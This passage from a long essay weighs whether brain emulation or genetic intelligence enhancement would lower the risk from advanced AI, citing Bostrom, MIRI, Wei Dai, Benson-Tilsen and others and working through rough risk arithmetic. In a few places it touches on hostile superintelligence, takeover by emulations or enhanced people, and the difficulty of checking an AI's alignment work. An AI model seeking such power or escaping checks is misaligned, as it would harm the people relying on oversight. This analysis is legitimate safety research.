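Proposals for making emulation practical tend to involve understanding some part of the brain well enough to simplify it, and AI companies could use general principles learned this way. With a perfect scanner, a team could copy and run a brain without learning any such principles, but no such scanner exists. A team that could copy a whole brain could have copied a small piece of cortex some years earlier, and an AI company could then enlarge that piece and train it for its own purposes.

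Shortcuts add to the risk. When researchers can't measure how some part of the brain works, they can use machine learning to train a substitute until the whole model performs well. But training a component to be useful is much easier than training it to be accurately human. The critic imagines an almost-emulation that resembles its original for thirty seconds and then slowly diverges, as the substitutes learn from experience in ways that no neuron would.

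People in the field list this kind of spillover among the benefits. The summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) recommends brain models partly as a way to "reverse-engineer evolution's solutions to hard computational problems". Schons hopes to study nature's computational solutions so that people can use them elsewhere. An AI company would be an obvious place to use such solutions, though neither remark shows that the research will find any.

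### How much AI developers have learned from brains

AI researchers have so far learned rather little from neuroscience. The idea of an artificial neural network came from biology, and so did part of the design that made such networks good at recognising images. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has no obvious origin in neuroscience, and neither do most of the past decade's improvements in training.

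Another recent analysis used this history to estimate how much sooner advanced AI would arrive if $100 million were spent on emulation. The analyst attributed about 3% of AI progress to neuroscience and estimated that $100 million was about 7% of a year's worldwide spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.21% of a year, so the money would bring advanced AI forward by less than a day. More generous assumptions gave about four days.

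An average of this kind can mislead, because the danger comes from occasional large advances. The analyst's more generous case allowed for a 20% chance, each decade, that neuroscience would supply a missing insight and bring AI forward by five years. Averaged out, that comes to little for any one grant, but each decade would bring either the full five-year speedup or none. The critic agrees that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI, but attributes this to neuroscience's limited progress so far. On that view, AI companies haven't adopted the brain's learning methods because nobody has found them yet, and a project close to a true emulation would have found them.

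One person who replied to the critic thought any leak would matter little, since AI companies are already improving their systems without help from brain research. The critic answered that if AI developers have nothing important left to learn from brains, emulation wouldn't be much use either. Supporters hope that an emulated person could make herself more intelligent and then get humanity out of danger, but she could do that only if human brains still had some important ability that AI lacked. To emulate her, researchers would first have to get that ability running on a computer, where AI developers could use it.

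This argument works well against people who want emulations for their intelligence, but less well against those who want them for their motives. An emulation no smarter than existing AI might still be valuable if we could trust it to check other systems' work, and reproducing human motives wouldn't necessarily give anyone a more powerful learning method. But we couldn't expect such an emulation to outthink a hostile superintelligence, so it would help mainly if something else had already stopped the race to build one.

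The sharpest disagreement in the replies was over maps of the brain's wiring, or connectomes. An AI safety researcher argued that developers would learn little they could use from a map of a whole brain. In his view, the cortex runs roughly the same learning algorithm throughout, and neuroscientists have already studied small samples of it in thousands of papers. A map also captures the brain at one moment, so it doesn't show the process of learning, though it may record what the animal has learned.

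He was more excited about what a map could reveal about the older parts of the brain, which produce innate drives such as loneliness and, perhaps, compassion. These parts consist of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each doing something different. Laboratories carefully characterise about ten groups a year, so studying them all at that rate would take centuries. A map would show which to study first. He expects this knowledge to help alignment much more than it helps anyone build AI, since companies can build very capable AI without knowing how compassion works.

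The critic partly accepted this, but thought that publishing a map would probably make partial emulations easier. The critic also distrusted this kind of argument, because many AI safety researchers have said that their work would speed up AI only slightly and help safety a lot, and the critic thinks the results have been bad. The researcher, who defended brain mapping, replied that each case still has to be judged on its merits. He shared the critic's main worry, agreeing that an organisation aiming at complete human emulations would probably do harm, but they disagreed about which parts of the work to exempt.

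### The case for getting emulations first

Salamon thought that humanity's chances were probably better if emulations came before AI, mainly because people would know fairly well what emulations would be like and so could design many of the necessary safeguards before they arrived.

She argued that emulations could give researchers more time to work on safety. If two countries are racing to build AI, each has a reason to skimp on safety. But suppose the leader is four years ahead, as she said the United States was with the nuclear bomb, and develops emulations that run a thousand times faster than a biological brain. Its emulated researchers would experience 4,000 years in which to work on safety before the other country caught up.

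Emulation would also let researchers think faster as computers sped up. If computers doubled in speed, an AI experiment that took a day would take half a day, and a human supervisor would have half as long to notice a problem. An emulated supervisor would think twice as fast, so the experiment would still seem to her to last a day. Salamon added that digital people might live indefinitely, which could make them more careful about the distant future.

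The argument about time depends heavily on how fast emulations run. Salamon assumed plentiful hardware, and present hardware falls well short of that. The analyst who estimated the effect of emulation spending also calculated that one human emulation would need about 20,000 high-end AI chips, at roughly $40,000 an hour, and would run at most about five times as fast as a biological brain, because the chips would have to keep exchanging signals. At that speed, a four-year lead becomes 20 years. Computers will improve before anyone has an emulation to run on them, but they would have to improve enormously to turn 20 years into 4,000.

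For the lead to help, the people in charge would also have to keep every team of fast emulations from rushing ahead. As Salamon observed, if human researchers can design advanced AI, emulated researchers can design it sooner. Four thousand years would be long enough for a great deal of safety research, but also for one impatient group to build a superintelligence before that research is finished.

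Eth offered reasons for optimism that don't depend on speed. Small errors in an emulation might be tolerable, because brains cope with small disturbances, whereas a small error in an AI's goals could be disastrous. Psychologists and psychiatrists already know something about spotting antisocial tendencies in people, and could screen emulations for them. A dangerous emulation that passed the screening would start with roughly human abilities, and Eth noted that none of the seven billion people who already had such abilities had managed to take over the world.

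### How copied minds could change

These advantages hold only while emulations stay much like the people they came from, and small inaccuracies could change that. Brains constantly alter their connections, so researchers would have to get both the wiring and the rules for these changes right. Sleep loss and common psychiatric drugs can noticeably affect memory or mood by interfering with the kinds of chemistry involved in these changes. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might seem normal at first and then develop like someone on a long course of an unfamiliar drug.

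Other changes would be deliberate. Eth thought emulations could modify themselves more than biological people can, and that every modification would carry some risk of altering their values. He expected them to be careful, because few people want to become someone whose goals they now reject. But Salamon warned that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. An owner could also save a copy of an emulated worker at peak productivity and go back to it whenever the worker began to feel differently. A dictator could do the same to keep his subjects loyal.

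Selection could change the population even if no individual changed. Suppose one of a hundred emulated workers finishes sooner because she cuts corners on safety. Employers want the speed, not the recklessness, so they double the number of copies of her every month and keep one copy of everyone else. After ten months there are 1,024 copies of her and 99 other workers, so 91% of the workforce cuts corners.

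Eth drew on Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes an economy where emulations do nearly all the work. Hanson expects market forces to favour workers who are smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today, and there is weaker evidence that they would be more law-abiding and better at preparing for disasters. All of these traits would help with alignment, but the economy would be far more competitive than ours, and firms might drop safeguards they felt they could not afford. Eth had hoped the public would insist on uploading unusually ethical people, but he concedes that in Hanson's world the market would probably have more influence on who got copied.

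### Facing two transitions

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that if emulations came first, the world might face two dangerous transitions, one to emulations and a later one to more powerful AI. He saw this as a reason to doubt that emulations should come first. If AI came first and went well, a friendly superintelligence could deal with any emulations that followed.

He also qualifies each of the usual arguments for emulation, according to an online reading group's summary, *Superintelligence 27*. We understand how people behave, but we would know less about modified emulations. Emulations might inherit human values, but this could require a more exact copy than an employer needs for a competent worker, and humans are often not very nice anyway. The change to an economy with emulations might be slower than the change to one with AI, leaving more time to respond, but a slow change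 also makes it more likely that many rival powers emerge and compete.

But emulations could also make the second transition safer. The new AI would be less of a shock to a world that already contained many fast digital minds, and those minds would be better placed than biological people to control it. The first group to develop emulations might also extend its lead and build AI with little interference. Bostrom concluded that emulation would probably reduce the risk from the first transition, but that its overall effect was unclear when the second was included.

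Eth disagreed with the conclusion more than with the reasoning. He accepted that the later move to AI would probably be much more dangerous than the arrival of emulations, so he wanted the best possible people to handle it. He thought a team of fast, carefully chosen emulations might fail to make AI safe, but that biological humans would be even more likely to fail.

According to Bostrom, promoting emulation makes more sense for people who doubt that ordinary humans will work out how to control AI. They should also be relatively unconcerned about brain-inspired AI, a second transition from emulations to AI, and competition among many powers. The case is stronger if emulations and AI are likely to arrive at about the same time, because a modest push could then change which came first. It is also stronger for people who want superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

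Yudkowsky and Soares clearly meet the condition about pessimism. They meet the one about timing only if governments halt AI, which may be why they combined their suggestion that researchers turn to emulation with a proposal for a halt.

Eth's own condition for promoting emulation was that it must not raise the chance of getting brain-inspired AI first. He thought probes small enough to record what happens inside and between neurons in a living brain might meet this condition. He believed emulation would almost certainly need them, because so much of the brain's processing takes place below the level of the whole cell. Brain-inspired AI could probably manage without them, since its designers could invent their own algorithms wherever they didn't know what the brain did. Better probes would therefore speed up emulation more than brain-inspired AI.

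This is an example of differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones so that they arrive in a safer order. Eth preferred speeding up the protective ones, because few people work on the probes and one more person would make a larger difference there. A campaign against neuroscience would face powerful interests and might lead researchers to dismiss all safety concerns as alarmism. Someone who fears spillover could therefore support work on the probes instead of opposing the field.

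But the premise about probes is disputed. In their 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom thought that researchers could scan dead brains and work out the rest from experiments on living neurons. Eth also admitted that probes would help brain-inspired AI more than AI designed from scratch, so they could do harm if emulation remained far behind.

### How close anyone is to an emulation

Neuroscientists have made the most progress on mapping the brain's wiring. The first map of a worm's nervous system cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Google Research has announced a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that having people correct the errors in a map of a mouse brain would alone cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks that researchers could make the whole map in about five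 years for $100 million. One reason is expansion microscopy, which swells brain tissue with a polymer so that ordinary light microscopes can pick out its finest parts. Another is software that reduces human checking by a factor of about 80.

Recording brain activity is much harder. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see each one fire. The best recordings of a worm with about 300 neurons cover half of them for a few minutes. Scientists have begun to record activity and map wiring in the same animal, and Google Research has released a preliminary dataset of this kind for a larval zebrafish. But Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording to lag behind mapping in large brains for the foreseeable future. If it does, researchers will have to infer what neurons do from what they look like and which molecules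 they contain, which gives them a reason to use the machine-learned stand-ins that worry the critic.

The most publicised result of 2026 shows how hard it is to judge such models. In March, Michael Andregg, chief executive of the start-up Eon Systems, announced that his company had uploaded a fruit fly, and in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) he claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for it. The company's technical account, published two days later, made more modest claims.

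Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a network of about 140,000 simplified neurons, connected according to the map of a real fly's brain. When the virtual fly touches sugar or dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. It then reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands to the body (a real fly has more than a thousand) and uses their activity to make the fly turn, speed up, groom or eat. Other software, trained to imitate real flies, controls the legs. The engineers chose many of the links between brain and body by hand. Signals from the eyes hardly affect what the fly does, and the model largely leaves out learning and hormones.

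Other researchers responded with a paper, *The digital sphinx*, in which they attached a simulated worm brain to a simulated fly body. After training, the combination moved convincingly, although a worm's brain clearly doesn't explain how a fly behaves. Carboncopies, a brain emulation foundation, called for careful definitions and agreed tests of success.

The dispute matters for AI safety because the case for emulation depends on what causes an emulation's behaviour. If a worm's brain can learn to run a fly's body, a machine might also learn to pass for a kind and sensible person without having that person's motives. But Eon's fly is some evidence that current work isn't very dangerous, because the model can't learn and so doesn't give AI developers the brain's way of learning.

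Larger efforts are planned. In November 2026 researchers at Stanford announced a plan to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), they want to train the model on data they will collect over five years, and doubts remain about whether the project is feasible or would be useful. A model that only learned to predict such data would not be an emulation.

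As for true emulation, Schons thinks a good model of a fly or a small fish could arrive within three to eight years. His optimistic guess for a mouse is the 2030s, at a cost of $1 billion. For a human, it is the late 2040s and tens of billions of dollars, though he says this could easily take another 20 to 50 years and cost ten times as much. He expects the first human model to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains.

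That last expectation is a problem for the safety argument, because a generic model would not have any particular person's motives, so nobody could vouch for it as they might for a friend or colleague. Eth placed such models between brain-inspired AI and emulation, somewhere on the rising side of his dip. Schons himself has become less certain that emulation will make AI safer, given how fast AI is advancing.

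### A sum with invented numbers

A simple calculation can show which of these disagreements matter most. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% if AI arrives first in the ordinary way, 30% if emulations arrive first (counting the risk from both the emulations and the AI that arrives later), and 60% if somebody hastens brain-inspired AI. Suppose also that a research programme has a probability *q* of making emulations come first and a probability *s* of hastening brain-inspired AI, and otherwise changes nothing.

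With the programme, the chance of catastrophe is

50% − (20% × *q*) + (10% × *s*).

The programme therefore helps only if *q* is more than half of *s*. If *q* is 5%, the risk falls from 50% to 49.5% when *s* is also 5%, but rises to 51% when *s* is 20%. The programme can lower the risk even when it is more likely to cause the bad outcome than the good one, because on these numbers the good outcome changes the risk twice as much.

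The answer depends heavily on the risk of Bostrom's second transition, when AI follows emulations. A total risk of 30% could come from a 12.5% chance of disaster when emulations arrive and then, if the world survives, a 20% chance when AI follows. If the second risk were 40%, the total would be 47.5%. Getting emulations first would then reduce the risk by only 2.5 percentage points, and the programme would help only if *q* were more than four times *s*. If the total is 30% but brain-inspired AI is hardly worse than the AI that companies are already building, so that hastening it raises the risk only to 52%, the programme helps whenever *q* is more than a tenth of *s*.

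Judging by the forecast dates, *q* seems tiny at present. The median guess for general AI among MIRI's researchers was about 2032, well over a decade before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. If *q* is 0.1% and *s* is 1%, the programme raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.08 percentage points. That is a reason not to fund it, and even to wish that nobody would, but a safety organisation would probably have more urgent things to campaign against.

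A long halt on advanced AI would change both probabilities. Emulation would have time to arrive first, so *q* might be 20% instead of a fraction of 1%. But *s* could also rise, because brain research might let people make progress on AI during the halt. The critic forcefully argues this point and regards emulation research as a form of AI research. Others reply that, once a halt is in place, emulation is the safest route forward. If *q* is 20%, the risk falls by two percentage points when *s* is 20% and rises by one when *s* is 50%.

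So someone who puts AI safety first could reasonably conclude that emulation research does more harm than good, and would then be a real opponent of it by the test in Section 1. But that conclusion depends on judging that *s* is more than about twice *q*, which other people with the same priorities deny. Such an opponent would also have more reason to object to research on how brains learn than to wiring maps, and need not object to other kinds of enhancement. The critic, for instance, opposes emulation research but welcomes neuroscience that might show how to make biological humans more intelligent.

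## Whether smarter humans would reduce or increase AI risk

A safety organisation with no objection to making people smarter could still fear what those people would do. Some might solve alignment, but others might find a faster way to build an AI that nobody can control. In 2008, Yudkowsky doubted that smarter humans were worth waiting for, but he now wants humanity to take the risk of creating them, provided that governments halt AI first.

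### Yudkowsky's doubts in 2008

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) considered the suggestion that people should make themselves smarter before anyone builds a smarter-than-human AI. He asked whether this was possible before asking whether it was desirable, to avoid getting attached to an option that didn't exist.

Yudkowsky doubted that enhancing human intelligence would be easier than building AI. The brain did not evolve to be improved later, and even changing the balance of its chemicals can trigger schizophrenia. He compared the task to inflating a bird to the size of a jumbo jet. An engineer who understood flight well enough to make a bird that size fly would find it easier to build the jet.

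Yudkowsky also doubted that enhancement would be powerful enough. Turning an average person into someone with an IQ of 140 would add little, because the world already has such people and it might take less effort to recruit one. Enhancement would make a difference only if it produced minds beyond any living human's. But those minds would be furthest from anything evolution had tested, so they would be more likely to go mad. A malicious one might also be creative enough to build its own self-improving AI. He granted that a kind human starts out with all the moral complexity that programmers would struggle to put into a machine.

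He had chosen AI over enhancement at the start of his career mainly because of timing. He feared that biology would be slow, that regulators would refuse to approve human experiments, and that enhanced people would still need years to learn their subject. If the people who could have worked on Friendly AI waited for them, somebody else might build a dangerous AI in the meantime, which could be fatal.

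Yudkowsky was not strongly confident in these views. He acknowledged that some technique might prove easier and safer than AI and powerful enough to matter, and added, "If so, I may switch jobs." He would have been pleasantly surprised if enhanced humans had built a Friendly AI before anyone else did.

His argument about timing assumed that AI development would continue. In the same chapter, he wrote that halting a technology tends to require unanimous agreement, which he thought impossible to get. He now campaigns for a halt, and slow methods of human enhancement look much more promising if AI development stops.

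### The argument for enhancement first

In 2004, the computer scientist Wei Dai suggested that the institute publicise the dangers of AI and explore intelligence enhancement instead of trying to build a Friendly AI itself, as he recalls in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). He made a fuller case for this in 2011.

Wei Dai argued that present-day humans seem barely clever enough to build a dangerous superintelligence. A safe one is presumably harder to build, and it would be a surprising coincidence if both required exactly the same intelligence. The risk of accidentally building a dangerous AI should therefore rise as builders become clever enough to build a superintelligence at all, then fall as they become clever enough to make it safe. Humans may now be able to build a dangerous one but not a safe one.

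He proposed investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, and trying to delay all serious work on AI until they had grown up. He thought that even if the plan ended in disaster, human values would be more likely to have some influence on what came afterwards.

Justin Shovelain, who had independently written a document arguing for the same order, told Wei Dai that most of its about two dozen readers agreed or nearly agreed. Shovelain had picked the readers, so they were not a representative sample, but their agreement suggests that the idea was respectable among people worried about AI.

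Yudkowsky had written that working on Friendly AI would do no harm if enhancement turned out to be much easier. Wei Dai asked what would happen if enhancement and dangerous AI were about equally hard and Friendly AI was much harder. Work on Friendly AI would then take money and talent away from enhancement, and might help someone build dangerous AI first.

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, replied in 2013, speaking only for himself. He thought people with IQs between 130 and 170 could solve the problem in 50 to 150 years if they asked the right questions and weren't in a race. If they failed, he would blame a lack of rationality and philosophical skill, and he wasn't confident that either keeps improving with IQ above about 140.

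Muehlhauser worried more that a powerful method of enhancement would spread widely and speed up economic growth and science in general. He reluctantly leaned towards thinking that a slower world had a better chance of getting AI right. He thought it would be very hard to reserve the method for safety researchers unless it had a drawback that put everyone else off, such as a 10% chance of cancer.

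This comes close to an AI safety argument against intelligence enhancement, and it came from the head of the organisation that critics accuse of opposing such enhancement. But Muehlhauser listed speeding up the research among the strategies that a person worried about AI might reasonably choose, and he did not call for anyone to stop it.

One reader objected to asking only whether a team of ordinary geniuses could build a Friendly AI. The reader thought we also need to know how often such a team would wrongly believe it had succeeded, and whether a smarter team would make that mistake less often. MIRI's leaders now put this point at the centre of their case.

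Wei Dai reopened the dispute in December 2025, arguing that MIRI's old plan was bad even given what people knew at the time. He said that a small team could not have found every hidden safety problem, that success would have given a few people enormous power, and that the plan had encouraged rivals to join the race. In the discussion, one defender of MIRI questioned whether it had ever planned to seize such power, but agreed that enhancement now looked like a much better bet than going straight for a Friendly AI. Another participant suggested that so few people had worked on enhancement because they thought MIRI was already doing it, as several had told him.

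### MIRI's present argument

Soares and Yudkowsky's current argument has three premises: that alignment is solvable but too hard for today's researchers, that enhanced researchers would still have ordinary human motives, and that a halt on AI would last long enough for them to grow up and solve it.

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on their book's website, Soares and Yudkowsky support the claim about difficulty by comparing today's alignment researchers to alchemists. Many alchemists sincerely thought they knew how to turn lead into gold, and they could not tell this feeling from real knowledge. Humanity usually survives such mistakes, because a failed experiment rarely kills anyone but the experimenter. With superintelligence there may be no second attempt, so researchers would have to know when they were right. Soares and Yudkowsky's model is Einstein, who worked out general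 relativity from very little evidence.

Einstein is also an awkward model. He spent his last decades on a unified theory of physics that never worked, so even the rarest scientific geniuses don't reliably know when they are right. Soares and Yudkowsky could reply that this is why they want people a step or two beyond him. But nobody has met such a person, so we can only guess that one would be less overconfident.

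AI companies hope instead to have AI systems do much of the alignment research. Soares and Yudkowsky object that an AI able to solve the problem would be clever enough to be dangerous, and that nobody would know how to check its answers. Some critics say that enhancement is the same plan with people in place of machines, and that it is worse because a company can restrict and monitor an AI in ways nobody would accept for a human. Others answer that humans already have roughly the right motives and need more intelligence, while an AI may have the intelligence but lack the motives.

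That answer works only if people keep their motives as they become more intelligent. Soares and Yudkowsky expect that they would if the enhancement were modest. The researchers would need to become clever enough to design a safe superintelligence, but not superintelligent themselves.

Even if all three premises hold, the two men think it very uncertain that enhancement would work in practice. They recommend it as the most promising of several things to try after a shutdown, and are more confident that it deserves much more investment than it gets.

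### How long the methods would take

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen of the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes genetic methods of this kind, compares the options in detail in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). The paper sets a goal of producing many people seven standard deviations above average in ability. At 15 IQ points per standard deviation, that is an IQ of about 205, which would occur naturally in about one person in a trillion.

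The embryo selection that companies now sell could not get anywhere near this. Benson-Tilsen cites genetic scores that explain about 12% of the variation in IQ, which implies a correlation of about 0.35 between score and IQ. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the scores of siblings vary only about 0.7 times as much as those of strangers. Choosing the best of ten embryos should therefore add about

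1.5 × 0.7 × 0.35 × 15 ≈ 5.5 IQ points.

Parents might value that, but it won't produce anyone smarter than today's best researchers.

Benson-Tilsen puts most of his hope in germline engineering, which means making a baby from a cell whose genome contains many variants linked to high intelligence. A laboratory might edit the genes of stem cells, or select repeatedly among cells in a dish. He calculates that this could raise the genetic score for intelligence by ten standard deviations. With a correlation of about a third between that score and IQ, IQ would rise by at least 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

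Fifty points would take an average embryo to 150, which is 55 short of his goal, so the parents would have to be exceptional or the scores would have to improve. The calculation also assumes that the genes' effects keep adding up far beyond the range anyone has measured. To develop into a healthy baby, the cell needs the right chemical marks on its DNA, and nobody fully understands how to put them there. This method is also the most politically contentious, and critics call it eugenics.

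Enhanced children would have to grow up before they could work on AI safety. One commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* (Benson-Tilsen, 2026), a later essay collecting reasons to fear enhancement, guessed that $200 million to $1 billion might get the technology working in five to ten years. If the children started doing useful research at about 20, the wait would be 25 to 30 years. Another commenter expected it to be nearer 50, since doctors would want to see one lightly modified generation reach adulthood safely before they made larger changes. Actual spending is much lower than the first commenter's estimate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant round for human enhancement planned to give out $2 million to $4 million in 2026, according to *SFF's HSEE grant round*, which is at most 2% of that commenter's lowest figure.

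Editing genes in adult brains would avoid the wait for children to grow up. But it is hard to get the editing tools into enough brain cells, the tools damage DNA, and many of the relevant genes had their effect in childhood. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper estimate is a gain of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. Even that would matter if it worked on someone with an IQ of 150, who might reach 195 and would already know her field.

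Brain-computer interfaces could also work on adults. Current implants make fewer than 10,000 connections with the brain, and Benson-Tilsen thinks a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million. The electrodes kill more neurons than they record. He is more hopeful about linking different parts of a brain, or two people's brains, than about linking a brain to a computer, because nobody knows how to write software that would help neurons think.

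### Whether more geniuses would speed up everything

Replying to Wei Dai's 2025 essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out that most of the world's existing geniuses don't work on AI safety. In his view, geniuses have done more to bring dangerous AI closer than to make AI safe. The simplest prediction is that more geniuses would speed up all research equally, so humanity would reach the same disaster sooner.

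Suppose dangerous AI needs 20 more years of work and alignment needs 30, so alignment arrives ten years too late. If enhanced researchers double the speed of both, AI arrives in 10 years and alignment in 15, which is still five years too late. For alignment to be ready by the time dangerous AI arrives, enhancement has to speed up alignment research at least 1.5 times as much as AI research. For instance, if it doubled the pace of AI research and tripled the pace of alignment research, each would take ten years.

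This assumes that the geniuses start work today. If they start in year 15, AI has five years of work left and alignment has 15, so they would have to speed up alignment three times as much as AI. If they start after year 20, they are too late.

A halt on AI development would remove this problem, but ordinary researchers would then finish alignment in year 30 without needing enhanced ones. Enhancement becomes important if alignment would take ordinary researchers much longer than a halt could last. Suppose it would take them 200 years and governments could keep up the halt for 50. If enhanced researchers took over in year 25 and worked ten times as fast, they would do the remaining 175 years of work in 17.5 years, finishing more than seven years before the halt ended. But if Muehlhauser was right that ordinary geniuses might need only 50 years, the halt alone could be enough.

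Byrnes considered three reasons why his simple prediction might be wrong. The first was that people slightly cleverer than today's AI developers might see the danger and stop. He saw little sign of this, because good judgement about AI seemed to him to have little to do with raw intelligence. The second was that cleverer politicians and executives might make better decisions. He answered that millions of people are already cleverer than those in charge, and that a few thousand supergeniuses wouldn't change how anyone gets power. The third was that parents might select for personality as well as intelligence. Byrnes had more sympathy for this idea and said he might work on the science himself, but he doubted that parents would select for truth-seeking often enough to outweigh the effect of more people growing up to run AI companies.

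He described his reply as about a quarter devil's advocacy, and he concluded only that enhancement would not change the overall picture much. So even the best-known objector in this dispute did not call for preventing it.

Benson-Tilsen wants enhancement to go ahead, but he has tried to list every way it could increase the danger from AI, including some he doesn't believe. One is that a large number of fairly clever people might help AI companies a great deal, while alignment would benefit mainly from a few extraordinary people. AI companies can run many experiments at once, and each new idea tends to suggest others. Alignment offers fewer useful experiments and depends more on patience and the ability to find flaws in one's own ideas.

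He also argues that a halt may be hard to enforce. Inspectors can find a giant data centre, but someone looking for a fundamentally new way to build AI may need only an ordinary computer and clever colleagues. Enhanced people would be especially good at this kind of work, and might be drawn to it. A few more geniuses would hardly speed up the slow work of persuading politicians to forbid it. Some research could therefore continue despite the halt in the example, and it might increase once the enhanced children grew up.

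On the other side, Benson-Tilsen (2025) argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that new ideas help more with alignment than with building powerful AI. A company can learn to build a powerful AI by trial and error, since its failures don't kill anyone. Whoever builds the first superintelligence has to understand alignment beforehand, and so needs brilliant people more.

He also applies a "reversal test". If more intelligence would raise the risk, then either less intelligence would lower it or humanity's current level is exactly the safest. He finds both unlikely. But Muehlhauser's preference for a slower world suggests one reason somebody might think less intelligence would help. If less intelligent researchers took another century to build AI, governments would have that much longer to prepare. The test is more convincing if AI is coming soon regardless, because making people less intelligent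 would then remove some of the talent needed to deal with it.

Benson-Tilsen adds that people would have less reason to gamble on AI if millions of human geniuses were already curing cancer and ageing. That might weaken the public case for AI, but companies would still have a commercial reason to build it, because they can copy a useful AI as soon as they have one, whereas each person takes years to educate.

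In January 2026 Wei Dai himself expressed doubts. He estimated that several million people have an IQ above 145, and observed that almost none of them were trying to reduce the risk from AI. Ten years earlier, the explanation could have been that they had never thought about it, but that had become less convincing. He inferred that good strategic judgement has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, smarter people might create harder problems without being any better at choosing which ones to work on.

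This is a serious concession from someone who had recommended enhancement since 2004. It undermines the hope that enhanced people would generally recognise the danger and stop building AI. MIRI's argument can still hold, because during an effective halt, a few hundred enhanced people choosing to work on alignment would be enough, whatever the others did. Without a halt, the others' choices would matter a great deal.

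### What enhanced people might want

Enhanced people might also come to want different things from the rest of us (value drift). Benson-Tilsen thinks this is much more likely with emulation than with genetic methods, because an engineered baby would still have a biological brain and a human childhood. He would stop at seven standard deviations because further changes would add risk for no good reason, but nobody knows what people would be like even at that level.

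Even without drift, a person with ordinary motives can do great harm. Benson-Tilsen compares enhanced people who lacked wisdom to a three-year-old with an adult's strength, who would want the same things as before but could break much more. He also suggests that the first parents to use the technology might be unusually reckless or keen to enlist their children in a cause, and that children who faced hostility for being enhanced might grow up with little loyalty to society.

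Enhanced people might also seize power. They might form a close community and make the same mistakes together, and everyone else might trust them too much. Soares and Yudkowsky accept that it is reasonable to fear a power grab. They think the problem is manageable if the researchers are visibly altruistic to begin with, gain intelligence slowly, and work in an institution with good incentives.

These safeguards would cover only the people who joined the alignment project. Benson-Tilsen assumes that the technology would have to be open to everyone, because restricting it to the morally deserving would be impractical and wrong. Most enhanced people would therefore not be screened for character. A few might want to build AI in secret, and the project's safeguards would not stop them.

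### A generation's wait

Even people who want to slow AI down don't usually ask for a delay long enough for children born through germline engineering to grow up. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If germline engineering took five years to develop, the first children would be about eight years old in 2040.

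Benson-Tilsen devotes an *FAQ* (2026) to the objection that AI will arrive while these children are still young. He thinks AI might well come within ten years but might also take many decades, and that starting early helps in the slower cases. In *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), he estimates that starting a successful plan *n* years earlier lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by about *n*/3 to *n*/2 percentage points. He gets this by multiplying *n* by the yearly chance of catastrophe around the time the plan would be finished.

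Suppose somebody puts a 90% chance on catastrophe within 20 years and spreads the other 10% evenly over the next 30, or about a third of a percentage point a year. If extra money meant that enhanced researchers were certain to solve alignment in year 30 instead of year 40, it would remove about 3.3 points of risk. With a one in ten chance of success, the benefit would fall to a third of a point.

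So short AI timelines make enhancement much less valuable, but not worthless. They are also a reason to prefer methods that work on adults, even though these are less developed, and to put more effort into securing a halt to AI development.

### Why enhanced humans could not keep pace

Soares and Yudkowsky reject one popular argument for enhancement, that people could use it to keep up with AI. They answer "No" in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on their book's website. They compare the idea to building a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car. Somebody could do this in principle, but nobody could have done it in 1908 to compete with the Model T, even with a twenty-year head start on the horse.

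They find brain-computer interfaces especially unconvincing for this purpose. A screen and a pair of eyes already deliver information to the brain very well. To do better, an implant would have to connect new knowledge to a person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists are far from knowing how the brain stores beliefs. Partial progress on that question could also help advance AI, as with emulation research. Even if an implant let someone operate ten computers at once, an AI could operate a million and work ten thousand times faster.

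A reply to the online essay *We have to Upgrade* argued that a partnership between a person and an AI would work for a few weeks or months at most. AI systems would keep improving while human brains stayed much the same, so the AI would soon be doing nearly all of the work.

None of this conflicts with wanting enhanced people to work on alignment. Enhanced researchers would not have to out-think a superintelligence if they could work out how to make one safe before anyone built it. Soares and Yudkowsky don't expect them to manage this during an AI race, even if medical AI made enhancement possible sooner. They want a large number of enhanced people to have years or decades for the work, with the AI companies shut down.

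They tell readers who dislike intelligence enhancement that both sides should first cooperate to stop AI, and can argue afterwards about whether governments should ban enhancement or subsidise it.

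## Why concern for future generations favours waiting

A halt long enough for enhanced children to grow up would last decades, and many people would die in that time who might have lived much longer with a superintelligence's help. Some supporters of life extension accept this because they hold the impersonal view, on which the good of all possible future people counts, including those whose existence depends on our choices. On the rival person-affecting view, the only effects that count are those on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. People who hold different views can want a cure for ageing equally strongly and still disagree by a factor of millions about how long it is worth waiting for one.

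### Bostrom's calculation

The standard argument for patience comes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He began by estimating how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It has about 10¹³ stars, and he supposed that an average star could support ten billion biological humans. The region could then hold 10²³ people at a time, so every second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

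His other estimate allows for people who run as software. Computers built around a star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ minds. All the stars together could support about 10³⁸ lives per century.

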